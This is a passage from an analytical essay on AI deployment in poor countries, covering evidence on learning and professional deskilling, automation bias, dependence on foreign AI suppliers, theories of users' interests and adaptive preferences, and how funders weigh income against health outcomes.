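Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the trial shows only that they learned less from those sessions, not that they lost any mathematics they already knew or that the gap lasted. AI tutoring can also add to learning, as it did in the supervised after-school programme in Edo State.

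### Learning less, or giving up sooner

Later experiments also suggest that how people use AI matters a lot. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use GPT-5, and then took the AI away without warning. In the larger of two such experiments, people who had been given access to the AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, while those who had not solved 77 percent. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

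Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may partly reflect who they were. They also earned the same however many problems they solved, so some may have stopped trying, and a pupil with an exam to pass might behave differently.

Using AI can also make people better at working without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a supervised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Students with access to AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and were still somewhat ahead a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

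Evidence from everyday use is more worrying. The World Bank describes a study of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. In the six months after they first used AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent. Exam scores fell less among pupils who kept spending as much time on homework. The effect was smaller for pupils who started using AI later, and the earliest users partly recovered, so families and schools may be learning to cope.

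Time spent studying has fallen in the United States too. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed ten years of data from mathematics software sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 27 percent. It fell by 31 percent among high-school pupils and did not change detectably among ten-year-olds.

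AI may also reduce the reward for having a skill. Only months after ChatGPT's release, detection software flagged at least one essay as AI-generated for 60 percent of applicants to a teaching fellowship competition in Ghana. According to the World Bank, reviewers gave less credit for a good essay when they suspected AI. This suspicion may hurt honest applicants who write well, especially those who lack connections and have few other ways to prove their ability.

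### Do professionals lose their skills?

Doctors who use AI for years might become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel growths that could turn into cancer and AI can highlight them on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI.

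The study had no comparison group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI, but they showed no lasting gain or loss once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

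The two studies counted slightly different things, but the Norwegian results suggest that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors. Neither study is conclusive, since both covered only a few doctors in rich health systems. Sánchez searched for comparable research from Latin America and found none.

Even a real loss of skill would not show that patients were worse off. In one randomized trial in Sánchez's review, AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. Suppose doctors gain that much when they have the AI and lose 6 points, as in Poland, when they do not. If *u* is the share of examinations without AI, the gains and losses cancel out when

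14.4 × (1 − u) = 6 × u,

which gives *u* ≈ 0.71. The AI could be out of action for more than two-thirds of examinations before patients lost on average. This mixes results from different hospitals, so it is only a rough guide. And if AI brings no benefit, as seems to have been the case for the experienced Norwegian doctors, any loss of skill makes it harmful.

Whether relying on AI erodes the skills of clinic staff in a poor country depends on what skills they already have. A health worker who has never learned to read an X-ray has no such skill to lose. But power cuts and lost connections make it more likely that she will have to work without AI, and if using AI keeps her from ever learning, her district may never have anyone who can check the AI's readings.

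Whole professions may face this problem. Junior staff learn partly by doing simple tasks, and the World Bank warns that employers who give those tasks to AI may later lack experienced people. Employers have little reason to pay for training when trainees can leave for another job. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) modelled a similar, so far theoretical, problem for society. When people work things out for themselves, they also add to general knowledge that others can use. If AI gives everyone good enough advice, people may stop making the effort, and this shared knowledge would grow more slowly.

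### Handing over judgement

People can also keep their skills but stop using them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor received six written cases and optional advice from an AI model. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Despite the course, those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others.

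The trial compared doctors whose AI advice contained occasional errors with doctors whose AI advice was error-free, so it does not show that AI with occasional errors is worse than no AI. KAUST's seminar notice, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), reports a drop in accuracy of 14 percentage points but wrongly describes the comparison group as doctors without AI. It also reports another trial in which training in AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points.

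Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly from 82 to 46 percent, and the share for inexperienced readers from 80 to 20 percent. The researchers made nearly a third of the suggestions wrong, far more than a real system would get wrong. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

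Health workers in Nairobi and Kano, by contrast, ignored most of the AI's advice, including good advice. Both the Pakistani doctors and the Kano health workers seem to have lacked the ability to tell good advice from bad. Without that ability, having the final decision gives a person little real control. An evaluator could measure this ability by recording how often users accept correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice.

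### Who controls the models, chips and data centres

Countries can also become dependent on the companies and governments that supply their AI. Running a large AI service requires advanced chips, data centres and a model. A few economies, above all the United States and China, control most of these. The World Bank calls these inputs "choke points" because whoever controls one can decide who else takes part. American cloud companies will probably spend more on AI in 2026 than many countries produce in a year.

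Governments already restrict supplies that other countries depend on. The United States requires licences to export advanced chips to certain buyers, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in much electronic equipment, and of the technology for processing them. An AI supplier could also raise prices, stop supporting a language, or leave a country whose regulations it dislikes. Courts in its home country may be able to demand data it stores abroad.

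In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and other services after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Nayara could not quickly replace the services, but it had some influence over them through an Indian court. A ministry in a smaller country might have had less influence.

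The World Bank adds that this kind of power "need not be exercised or even articulated to be effective", which is close to Pettit's view. The Bank compares AI with genetically modified crops. Countries with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international agreement on the safety of such crops early, while countries closer to the United States ratified it late or never. Quiet pressure could explain this pattern, but it could also arise because countries with similar views trade more with each other.

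Foreign companies sometimes depend on the host country. A company that has built a data centre cannot move it, so the government can then raise taxes or change the rules. Companies therefore ask for guarantees before they build. India, for example, has promised foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. Minerals also give poor countries some bargaining power, but it is limited because most cannot process what they mine.

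### Adopt, adapt, then advance

Some governments want "AI sovereignty", meaning their own chips, data centres and models. The World Bank thinks this is usually a mistake for poor countries. A national data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and small national systems cost far more per user than large shared ones. That money could have gone to schools or clinics.

The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing AI, then adapt it to their own languages, data and institutions, and only later try to advance the technology itself. Most can benefit without reaching the last stage. The Bank also says that importing AI tools is not enough, and presents its plan as a way to avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier. In practice this means buying from several suppliers, setting rules for data, bargaining jointly with other countries, and using open-weight models, which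 anyone can download and run.

Buying a foreign AI service and keeping a backup may be better than relying on the foreign supplier alone or building a domestic service. Suppose a health ministry can buy a foreign service for $1 million a year or build its own for $5 million. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the foreign supplier cuts it off, which would cost the ministry $20 million. If the ministry also paid $0.3 million a year to keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, a cut-off would cost $4 million instead.

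| Option | Yearly price | Expected loss from a cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service alone | $1.0m | 5% × $20m = $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Foreign service with backup | $1.3m | 5% × $4m = $0.2m | $1.5m |
| National system | $5.0m | none | $5.0m |

The national system becomes the cheapest option only if a cut-off is very likely or its cost is enormous. This calculation leaves out a harm Pettit would stress. A ministry afraid of being cut off may change its policies to please the supplier. A backup reduces that harm too, because the ministry has less to fear.

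Open-weight models are a particularly good protection because nobody can take back a copy that a ministry has downloaded. The ministry still needs chips to run the model, and its copy will fall behind newer ones. The share of important new models that are open has been falling since 2020, so this option may get worse.

### A new form of dependency?

Critics on the left think the problem goes beyond the choice of supplier. In the 1950s and 1960s, Latin American economists such as Raúl Prebisch argued that poor countries stayed poor because they exported cheap raw materials and imported expensive manufactured goods. Several writers now make a similar argument about digital technology. Michael Kwet (2019) argued that American companies' control of software, hardware and networks gives them a colonial kind of power over countries such as South Africa. Abeba Birhane (2020) wrote that Western AI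 is often poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. On this view, poor countries supply data, minerals and cheap labour, and buy back the finished product.

People who label data for AI systems have little power to negotiate because a few large buyers can choose among workers all over the world. A 2023 investigation cited by the World Bank found that some Kenyan data labellers earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. Their work included looking at graphic content.

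The older theory, though, had trouble explaining South Korea and Taiwan, which grew rich while relying on American markets and foreign technology. Samsung began making memory chips in the 1980s with a design licensed from an American company, and later became the world's largest producer. This looks like adopting, adapting and then advancing. But South Korea's government also protected and subsidised domestic companies and pushed them to export, so the country's success doesn't show that buying foreign technology is enough.

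The critics are persuasive about who holds power and who makes the profits, but less so if they mean that using foreign AI keeps a country poor, because going without it could easily leave the country even poorer. The most important factor is probably whether local people learn to modify, run and replace the AI systems they buy. A government could check this by asking whether its own engineers could move a service to another model within a month.

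### Vaccines, roads and electricity

Everyone depends on things they could not make for themselves. Few people who take a vaccine could produce it, and most cities would be in serious trouble within days of losing electricity. If this kind of dependence is harmless, dependence on AI may be too. Refusing a useful tool can also reduce agency. If a district without a radiologist turns down software that reads X-rays, its patients go undiagnosed and the district is no more independent than before.

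This objection defeats the idea that dependence is always bad. But the three tests give different results for different technologies:

| | Loss if the supplier stops | Can users leave? | Can users influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | New babies go unprotected, but people who have had it stay immune | Governments can buy from several makers | Through the health ministry |
| Village road | Small at first, growing as the road decays | Rarely | Through local government |
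| Electricity grid | Large and immediate | Only those who can afford solar panels or a generator | Through regulators and elections |
| Foreign AI adviser | Depends on the skills and staff that remain | Only if another service works in their language | Usually very little |

Familiar technologies can fail these tests too. In 2021 India stopped most exports of COVID-19 vaccines during its own epidemic, and many African countries that had counted on Indian doses waited months for them. Most governments concluded that they should find more suppliers and build some production of their own, and hardly any concluded that they should give up vaccines.

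AI can replace the judgement people need to notice its mistakes. A health worker who has always followed the software, for example, may not recognise a wrong diagnosis. Aviation has faced this problem for longer, and American regulators advised pilots to limit their use of the autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. A clinic could likewise ask its staff to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or to work without it one day a month. This would take some time, and diagnoses would be somewhat less accurate on the day without AI, but patients would still benefit from it for the rest of the month.

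## What serving a user's interests means

A clinic that makes its staff work without AI one day a month overrides what many of them would choose, partly for their own good. Whether this serves them depends on what their interests are. AI developers face the same question, because they often call a system "aligned" when it serves its user's interests. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. For judging whether a deployment benefits poor people, four accounts of their interests matter most:

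1. Interests are what users choose. Economists call this revealed preference.
2. Interests are what users say satisfies them, for example when they rate an answer.
3. Interests are what users would want if they were well informed.
4. Interests are what is good for users on an objective account, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

### What AI systems learn from choices

Choices and ratings are easy to record, so developers rely on them heavily. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes such methods as a dominant approach to alignment. It adds that the preferences are recorded at one point in time, so the model keeps following them while its users and the world change.

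To turn choices into a score, developers usually assume that people tend to pick what they value more. If *U* is the value a person puts on an answer and β is how reliably they choose by value, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A) = e^(βU(A)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B))).

Suppose people choose A 73 percent of the time. Then β × (U(A) − U(B)) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, and if β is positive, A gets the higher score. But the product is also 1 if both β and the difference in value are negative, so the same choices fit someone who values B more and reliably picks the worse answer. Hardly anyone behaves like that, but choices alone cannot rule it out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to earlier work on inferring preferences. Anyone who infers interests from choices has to assume something about how well people choose,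 and that assumption is shaky for a farmer buying a pesticide whose label he cannot read.

The people who compare the answers are also usually annotators, not the eventual users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it would make their own lives go better. The model therefore learns a standard for good answers that may not suit, for example, a farmer in Kenya.

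### A farmer and a woman who turns down schooling

Suppose Otieno, who grows maize in western Kenya, finds caterpillars eating his crop. He asks an AI adviser which pesticide to buy and says he doesn't want an explanation. Salma, who is 24, lives in a village in the Pakistani province of Sindh. A charity offers her a free AI reading tutor that works by phone, and she says she needs no schooling. No woman in her family has ever been to school, and she has never thought of it as open to her. (Both people are invented.)

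| Account of interests | What serves Otieno | What serves Salma |
|---|---|---|
| What they choose | The name of the pesticide | Leaving her alone |
| What they say satisfies them | The same, if he rates short answers highly | The same, if she says she is content |
| What they would want if well informed | The name, plus any fact that would change his decision, such as a danger to his skin | Unclear |
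| What is objectively good for them | The same, with an explanation available if he asks | A real opportunity to learn to read |

The accounts nearly agree about Otieno. His rating is weak evidence, because he gives it weeks before he can see whether the maize has recovered. But a well-informed person can reasonably want an answer without an explanation, especially if the shop closes in an hour. Nussbaum's capability of practical reason doesn't require him to learn about insects either. The Turkish pupils who copied answers from a chatbot lost something because they were in school to learn, whereas Otieno wants to save his crop. The case for teaching him is stronger if he has the same problem every year and might lose the service.

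Salma is a much harder case. If being well informed means knowing that the course is free, takes twenty minutes a day and has worked for women like her, she might accept or still refuse. If it means having gone to school as a girl, she would probably value schooling, but we would then be consulting a woman who had lived a different life. If she had grown up among musicians, she might value music most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences are a reasonable target when people are only learning facts or thinking harder. They see no such target when a person's values have changed to fit oppressive surroundings, because the new values are no better informed than the old ones.

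### The adaptive-preference argument

Sen and Nussbaum would not treat Salma's refusal as final. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who have long gone without something often stop wanting it, or become content without it.
2. What they want then reflects what was available to them, so it is poor evidence of what is good for them.
3. A standard based on what they want, or on how content they are, therefore counts their deprivation as a small loss or none.
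4. The deprivation is in fact a serious loss.

It follows that giving people what they want does not always serve their interests.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described one way the first premise can become true. A fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In Elster's account, this change is unconscious and happens because wanting the impossible is painful. It differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

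Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The widows may have adapted to their deprivation, or they may have thought it unwise to complain to an interviewer. Ingrid Robeyns's textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* cites a British study by Tania Burchardt of 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay, though poorer pupils may have needed a wage. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real but quotes David Clark's view that the evidence for it is limited and hard to interpret.

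The second premise is too strong if it covers every preference that has adapted to circumstances. A 35-year-old who no longer hopes to play professional football has adapted sensibly. The philosopher Serene Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences by their content as well as their origin. In her definition, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in better conditions. Salma's refusal probably meets the second condition. We would need to know more about her life to judge whether it meets the other two.

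A defender of preferences can dispute the third premise. A woman who puts up with one meal a day because she cannot get two would still prefer two if someone offered them, so the problem is her options rather than her preferences. This reply works well against the claim that poor people want to be poor. It does not rebut the premise for reported contentment, which can be high on one meal a day, or for people who refuse a better option even when it is available.

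The fourth premise assumes that something can be bad for people even if they don't mind it. A strict believer in preferences denies this, but few people would deny it about hunger or early death. Khader keeps to basic flourishing because cultures agree more about that than about the good life as a whole. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, goes further and accepts that her list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. The argument therefore shows that contentment is an unreliable standard, but not that an outsider knows better than Salma whether she should spend her evenings learning to read.

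### Khader's warning

Khader supports helping people with adaptive preferences, but she warns that outsiders easily see them where there are none. Robeyns describes three mistakes that Khader identifies, and the charity could make any of them with Salma.

The charity could mistake an outside obstacle for Salma's own attitude. Perhaps she would love to read, but her mother-in-law controls the phone, and "I don't need it" is the polite way to say so. The charity might also overlook a trade-off. If she spends three hours a day fetching water and earns a little from embroidery in the evening, twenty minutes of lessons would reduce her earnings, and she may value reading but need the money more. Or the charity could fail to recognise a way of living well that differs from its own, such as being the person in the village who knows hundreds of songs and stories by heart.

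*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach and argues that development workers should distinguish between the states of mind that people now call adaptive preferences. If Salma wants to read but thinks it impossible, meeting a neighbour who has learned may be enough, but if she is afraid to say she wants to, the neighbour's visit could get her into trouble.

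Khader recommends that the charity talk with the women, find out how the preference affects their lives, and work out any change with them. Nussbaum has described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who seemed to accept hunger and dirty water until a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their wants may have changed, or they may have wanted these things already but had no one to tell, but in either case talking with them revealed more than their earlier silence had.

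An AI service that relies only on past choices can do the opposite. If Salma skips two messages about lessons, a system that learns from her clicks will send her fewer of them, and schooling will seem even less open to her. Ratti and Graves note that AI tools shape what people think they could achieve by making some things visible and hiding others. But a chatbot built to change her mind could wear her down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that nobody has a clear test for telling legitimate from illegitimate influence on people's values.

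The difficulty remains when evaluators measure capabilities. If villagers choose which capabilities count, women who think schooling is closed to them may leave it off the list. And once the tutor is available, an evaluator may record Salma's refusal as a free choice even though she still believes reading is not for women like her.

### Justified help and paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. Offering Salma a tutor is not paternalistic, because she can refuse, but making her family's food aid depend on her attending lessons would be.

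London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt a case in which interference seems right. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One means to go uptown but absent-mindedly steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. London, a philosopher, and Heidari, a computer scientist, think such interference with a competent adult is justified only if it meets four conditions:

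- The helper knows what the other person would choose on reflection, given that person's own values.
- The other person is missing a fact that would change the choice.
- There is no way to tell him in time.
- The interference does no more harm than the mistake would.

The third condition rules out nearly all paternalism by chatbots. A chatbot can tell Otieno that a pesticide burns the skin, so it has no excuse for withholding the pesticide's name until he completes a safety lesson, or for refusing to answer because he would learn more by finding out for himself. Paternalism toward Salma would also fail the first condition, because nobody yet knows what she would choose on reflection.

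People can also ask for interference in advance. London and Heidari give the example of an older person who, in a calm moment, installs software that cuts off scam calls. Cutting off those calls respects the person's own plan, and respecting people's plans is the reason for thinking of interests in terms of plans.

### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari add two standards for judging a person's capability set, *Q*. The first is a floor, the minimum level of each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities that everyone is entitled to. The part of *Q* that keeps a person at or above the floor is her real freedom, *Q\**. The second standard is her life plan, the considered goals that make up a good life for her. They distinguish these goals from passing preferences, such as Otieno's impatience on a busy morning.

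The model scores an option separately on each goal, and never adds the scores together. An option is maximal if no other available option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. An AI system's effect on someone is then permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. If she had at least one option above the floor, she still has one.
2. For each maximal option she had before, she now has one at least as good on every goal.

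Suppose Otieno has two goals, a good harvest and time with his children, and scores each out of 10. He can work long hours or short ones.

| | Long hours (harvest, children) | Short hours (harvest, children) | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6, 3 | 4, 5 | 9 |
| With an AI pest adviser | 7, 3 | 4, 5 | 10 |
| With an AI-run buying scheme | 9, 3 | 2, 5 | 12 |

Both options are maximal at the start because each is better on one goal. The pest adviser improves one option and leaves the other unchanged, so it is permissible and also helps the farmer. The buying scheme pays more to farmers who work long hours and lowers prices for the rest. It breaks the second condition because the farmer no longer has an option that matches a score of 4 for harvest and 5 for time with his children. An evaluator who added up the scores would still choose the scheme, because it produces the highest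 total.

In this model, a benefit can also be weak or meaningful. A weak benefit adds an option that matters little to the person, such as playing music by voice instead of by hand. A meaningful benefit improves her real freedom or helps her advance her life plan. This distinction helps in judging claims of benefit, since nearly any gadget gives somebody a weak benefit.

It fits very poor people less well. The first condition protects those who already have an option above the floor, but many of the people whom development projects try to reach have none. For them, London and Heidari add only a minimal duty not to make things worse. Their formula for improving real freedom also leaves these people out. It compares a person's new options above the floor with her old ones, so if she had none, there is nothing to compare and lifting her above the floor doesn't count. This is clearly a slip,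 since they write that such cases are the most significant benefits. Comparing her new options with everything she could do before would fix it.

Honest but bad advice is a harder problem. London and Heidari judge a system by the options people have before they choose, and one of their examples of meaningful benefit is generative AI for small businesses. In the Kenyan trial of a WhatsApp adviser, the weaker business owners kept all their old options and got some new suggestions, but did worse. It isn't obvious how their model could count this as a harm, so an evaluator would still need a trial to detect it.

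### Paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination

The model treats each of these wrongs as a way of getting a person to act on someone else's goals. Suppose the organisation behind Otieno's crop adviser wants to influence what he grows:

| Wrong | What makes it wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | It limits his choice for his own good without meeting the four conditions | A charity hides tobacco prices because it thinks he should grow food |
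| Coercion | It threatens to make him worse off, with no right to do so | A company will delete his farm records unless he sells through its app |
| Deception | It controls what he knows | The adviser hides a cheaper fertilizer that works as well |
| Exploitation | It uses him for someone else's material gain | The company takes nearly all the profit from his better harvest, because no other adviser speaks his language |
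| Domination | It has the power to make him do what it wants, whatever he values | He can no longer farm without the adviser, and plants whatever the company needs |

Coercion and deception are often used to commit the other wrongs, but exploitation requires neither. Otieno might understand the company's terms and accept them as better than nothing. London and Heidari still count this as a wrong if the terms are unfair, because everyone is entitled to be treated as an equal. That seems right, so a deployment can wrong Otieno even if it raises his income and satisfies him. Their view leaves open what share of the profit would be fair.

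### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that an AI system should simply satisfy preferences, but they argue that it should instead meet standards suited to its role. For example, a tutor should sometimes withhold an answer, but a crop adviser should not, even if the same person uses both. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest asking what a good assistant would do. It would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, help the user become better informed but leave hard choices to them, put the user's values ahead of momentary requests, and refuse to harm other people.

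This gives better guidance than London and Heidari's model on how to talk to Salma. A good assistant would mention the reading lessons, ask what she thinks of them, and accept her answer without treating it as a reason never to mention them again. London and Heidari's model gives better guidance on what she is owed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards, but Salma may be left out of that negotiation, or may ask for very little if she is included. A floor protects her even if she never asks for anything. The two proposals are compatible, so a charity could use the floor to decide what to provide and the ideal of a good assistant to decide how.

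### When the user is not the person affected

All four accounts concern the user, but in many deployments the result mainly affects someone else. When a clinician uses a diagnostic tool, the diagnosis affects the patient. When an official uses a model to choose who receives cash aid, a poor family may never learn that the model exists. London and Heidari apply their conditions to anyone a system meaningfully affects, including a job seeker whose application it filters out.

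The user's satisfaction can be badly misleading. In Kano, health workers nearly always said the AI had helped, though their care plans contained almost as many errors as before. Patients' choices may be no better a guide, because patients don't choose which software the clinic uses.

The distinction also changes what counts as paternalism. When software in Nairobi made clinical officers acknowledge a red warning before continuing, it restricted them to protect their patients. Interference to protect a third person is not paternalism, so it doesn't have to meet the four conditions. The clinic's AI-free day is easier to defend for the same reason, provided it makes care safer.

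*Nurturing Capabilities* (Khullar, Nalin and colleagues, 2025) shows that one AI tool can affect many people. The team worked with Noora Health, a charity whose 16 nurses in India answer health questions that patients and their families send by WhatsApp. About a million people had signed up. Many messages were not medical, so the team used an AI model to send only the medical ones to the nurses.

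The model missed about 1 percent of medical messages, which the researchers estimated at 100 a day. The charity found that unacceptable, so two telephone trainers checked everything the model had labelled non-medical. Over a 40-day deployment, the nurses' share of incoming messages fell from around 60 to 40 percent, and they handled record numbers of medical queries. But the trainers' workload became unmanageable, and one worried about taking leave because her colleague would have to cover for her. The charity later added three trainers. Nurses were still overworked, partly because managers now expected more of them.

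An evaluation of only the intended users, the nurses, would have missed the burden on the trainers. It would also have missed some of what the nurses wanted. They valued their relationships with the families, but the filter had been removing thank-you messages, which the team later sent back to the nurses.

When the system missed a medical message, the patient bore the risk. At first it treated all voice notes and pictures as non-medical, though most were medical, and this probably affected people who find writing difficult the most. The team corrected it within weeks. Switching to a cheaper model cut costs from $10 to $5 a day but raised the share of medical messages missed from 0.60 to 0.83 percent. The researchers count each percentage point as 100 messages a day, so this left trainers about 23 more to catch daily. The study measured the effects on staff, so it cannot show whether any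 patient was harmed.

London and Heidari do not settle whose interests should come first when they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers collecting judgements about harm could ask the people it would affect most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about it. At Noora Health, that would mean asking patients, as well as nurses and managers, whether saving $5 a day is worth 23 more messages that someone might miss.

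## Weighing one objective against another

Noora Health's team accepted more missed medical messages when it switched to a cheaper model that saved $5 a day. Funders make larger trade-offs of the same kind whenever they choose between a deployment that raises incomes and one that improves health.

### The rate behind every choice

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two AI deployments. A crop adviser would double consumption for 1,000 people for a year, and a clinic tool would save 300 years of healthy life. If a healthy year is worth *r* doublings, the two are equally good when

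300 × r = 1,000,

which gives *r* ≈ 3.3. A funder that picks the crop adviser for its benefits is treating a healthy year as worth less than 3.3 doublings, and one that picks the clinic tool is treating it as worth more. Neither may ever have thought of a number. In *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, the research organisation IDinsight points out that anyone with a limited budget makes such judgements, usually without stating them.

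One choice reveals only an upper or lower limit on the rate, and the funder may have had another reason for it, such as better evidence for the crop adviser. But a funder that never states a rate can easily contradict itself. Suppose a ministry's health department turns down 1,500 doublings to save 300 healthy years, while its agriculture department turns down 300 healthy years to get 1,000 doublings. Together they get 300 healthy years and 1,000 doublings. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have gotten the same 300 healthy years but 1,500 doublings.

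### How GiveWell sets its rates

GiveWell, the American charity evaluator, publishes its rates and calls them moral weights. GiveWell (2025) gives these values, which it last updated in July 2025:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of one healthy year to illness or disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
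| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Preventing the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

At GiveWell's rate of 2.3 doublings per healthy year, the clinic tool is worth 690 doublings, less than the crop adviser's 1,000. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has used a somewhat higher rate, valuing a DALY at 2 units of the natural logarithm of income. A doubling is ln(2) ≈ 0.69 of a unit, so a DALY was worth about 2.9 doublings. At that rate, the clinic tool is worth 866 doublings, still less than the crop adviser.

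Until 2019, GiveWell based its numbers on values its staff submitted, which early that year put a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. After a survey in Ghana and Kenya, GiveWell raised both to 100. It then asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued lives at different ages, and adjusted the figures to fit their answers. To value a healthy year, it divided the value of preventing a death at each age by the number of years a person of that age can expect to live, and averaged the results for ages ten and up. For instance, if preventing a forty-year-old's death is worth 86 and that person can expect 37 more years, each year is worth 86 ÷ 37 ≈ 2.3.

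GiveWell is dissatisfied with this approach, which it says rests on "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". The weights also leave out autonomy, so a deployment whose only benefit was giving women more say over their own lives would score zero. GiveWell acknowledges this gap and says it would look for ways to include such benefits.

Since 2025 GiveWell has used a second rate for up to $10 million set aside for programmes that raise incomes. It judges these programmes as if saving a life were worth about 50 doublings instead of 100 (GiveWell, 2025). By its standard weights, some of this money will do only half as much good as it could elsewhere, which is the same problem the ministry faces, on a smaller scale. GiveWell's reason is that some of its donors and staff, and some of the people it tries to help, value income more than the standard weights imply. That is a reasonable way to spend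 a small part of a budget if nobody knows the right rate. In a 2026 podcast, *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says these questions have no "clear true answers".

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell paid for the survey because hardly anyone had asked very poor people how they would make these trade-offs. IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people in four parts of Ghana and Kenya between May and September 2019 (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*). Respondents consumed an average of $329 a year, and more than half could not read and write.

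The interviewers used two methods. In the first, they described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would cut this to 15. They asked what people would pay for it, in instalments if they liked. The average was $393 in PPP terms for a reduction in risk of 5 in 1,000, which implies a value per life of

$393 ÷ 0.005 ≈ $78,600.

This is more than double what economists would predict by the usual method, which takes values from rich countries and scales them down to account for lower incomes.

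In the second method, people chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme would save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another would save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers then raised the number of grants to see when people would switch. On average, people valued saving one young child as much as about 91 grants.

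IDinsight converted both sets of answers into doublings of consumption, and GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports the results. The two sets can lead to opposite choices between the crop adviser and the clinic tool. Suppose the tool's 300 healthy years come from saving five young children, who each live another 60 years in good health. The tool is then better if a child's life is worth more than 200 doublings.

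| Source of the rate | One young child's life | Five lives | Better deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's rate for income programmes | about 50 | 250 | Crop adviser |
| GiveWell's standard rate, ages one to four | 127 | 635 | Crop adviser |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 715 | Crop adviser |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 1,590 | Clinic tool |

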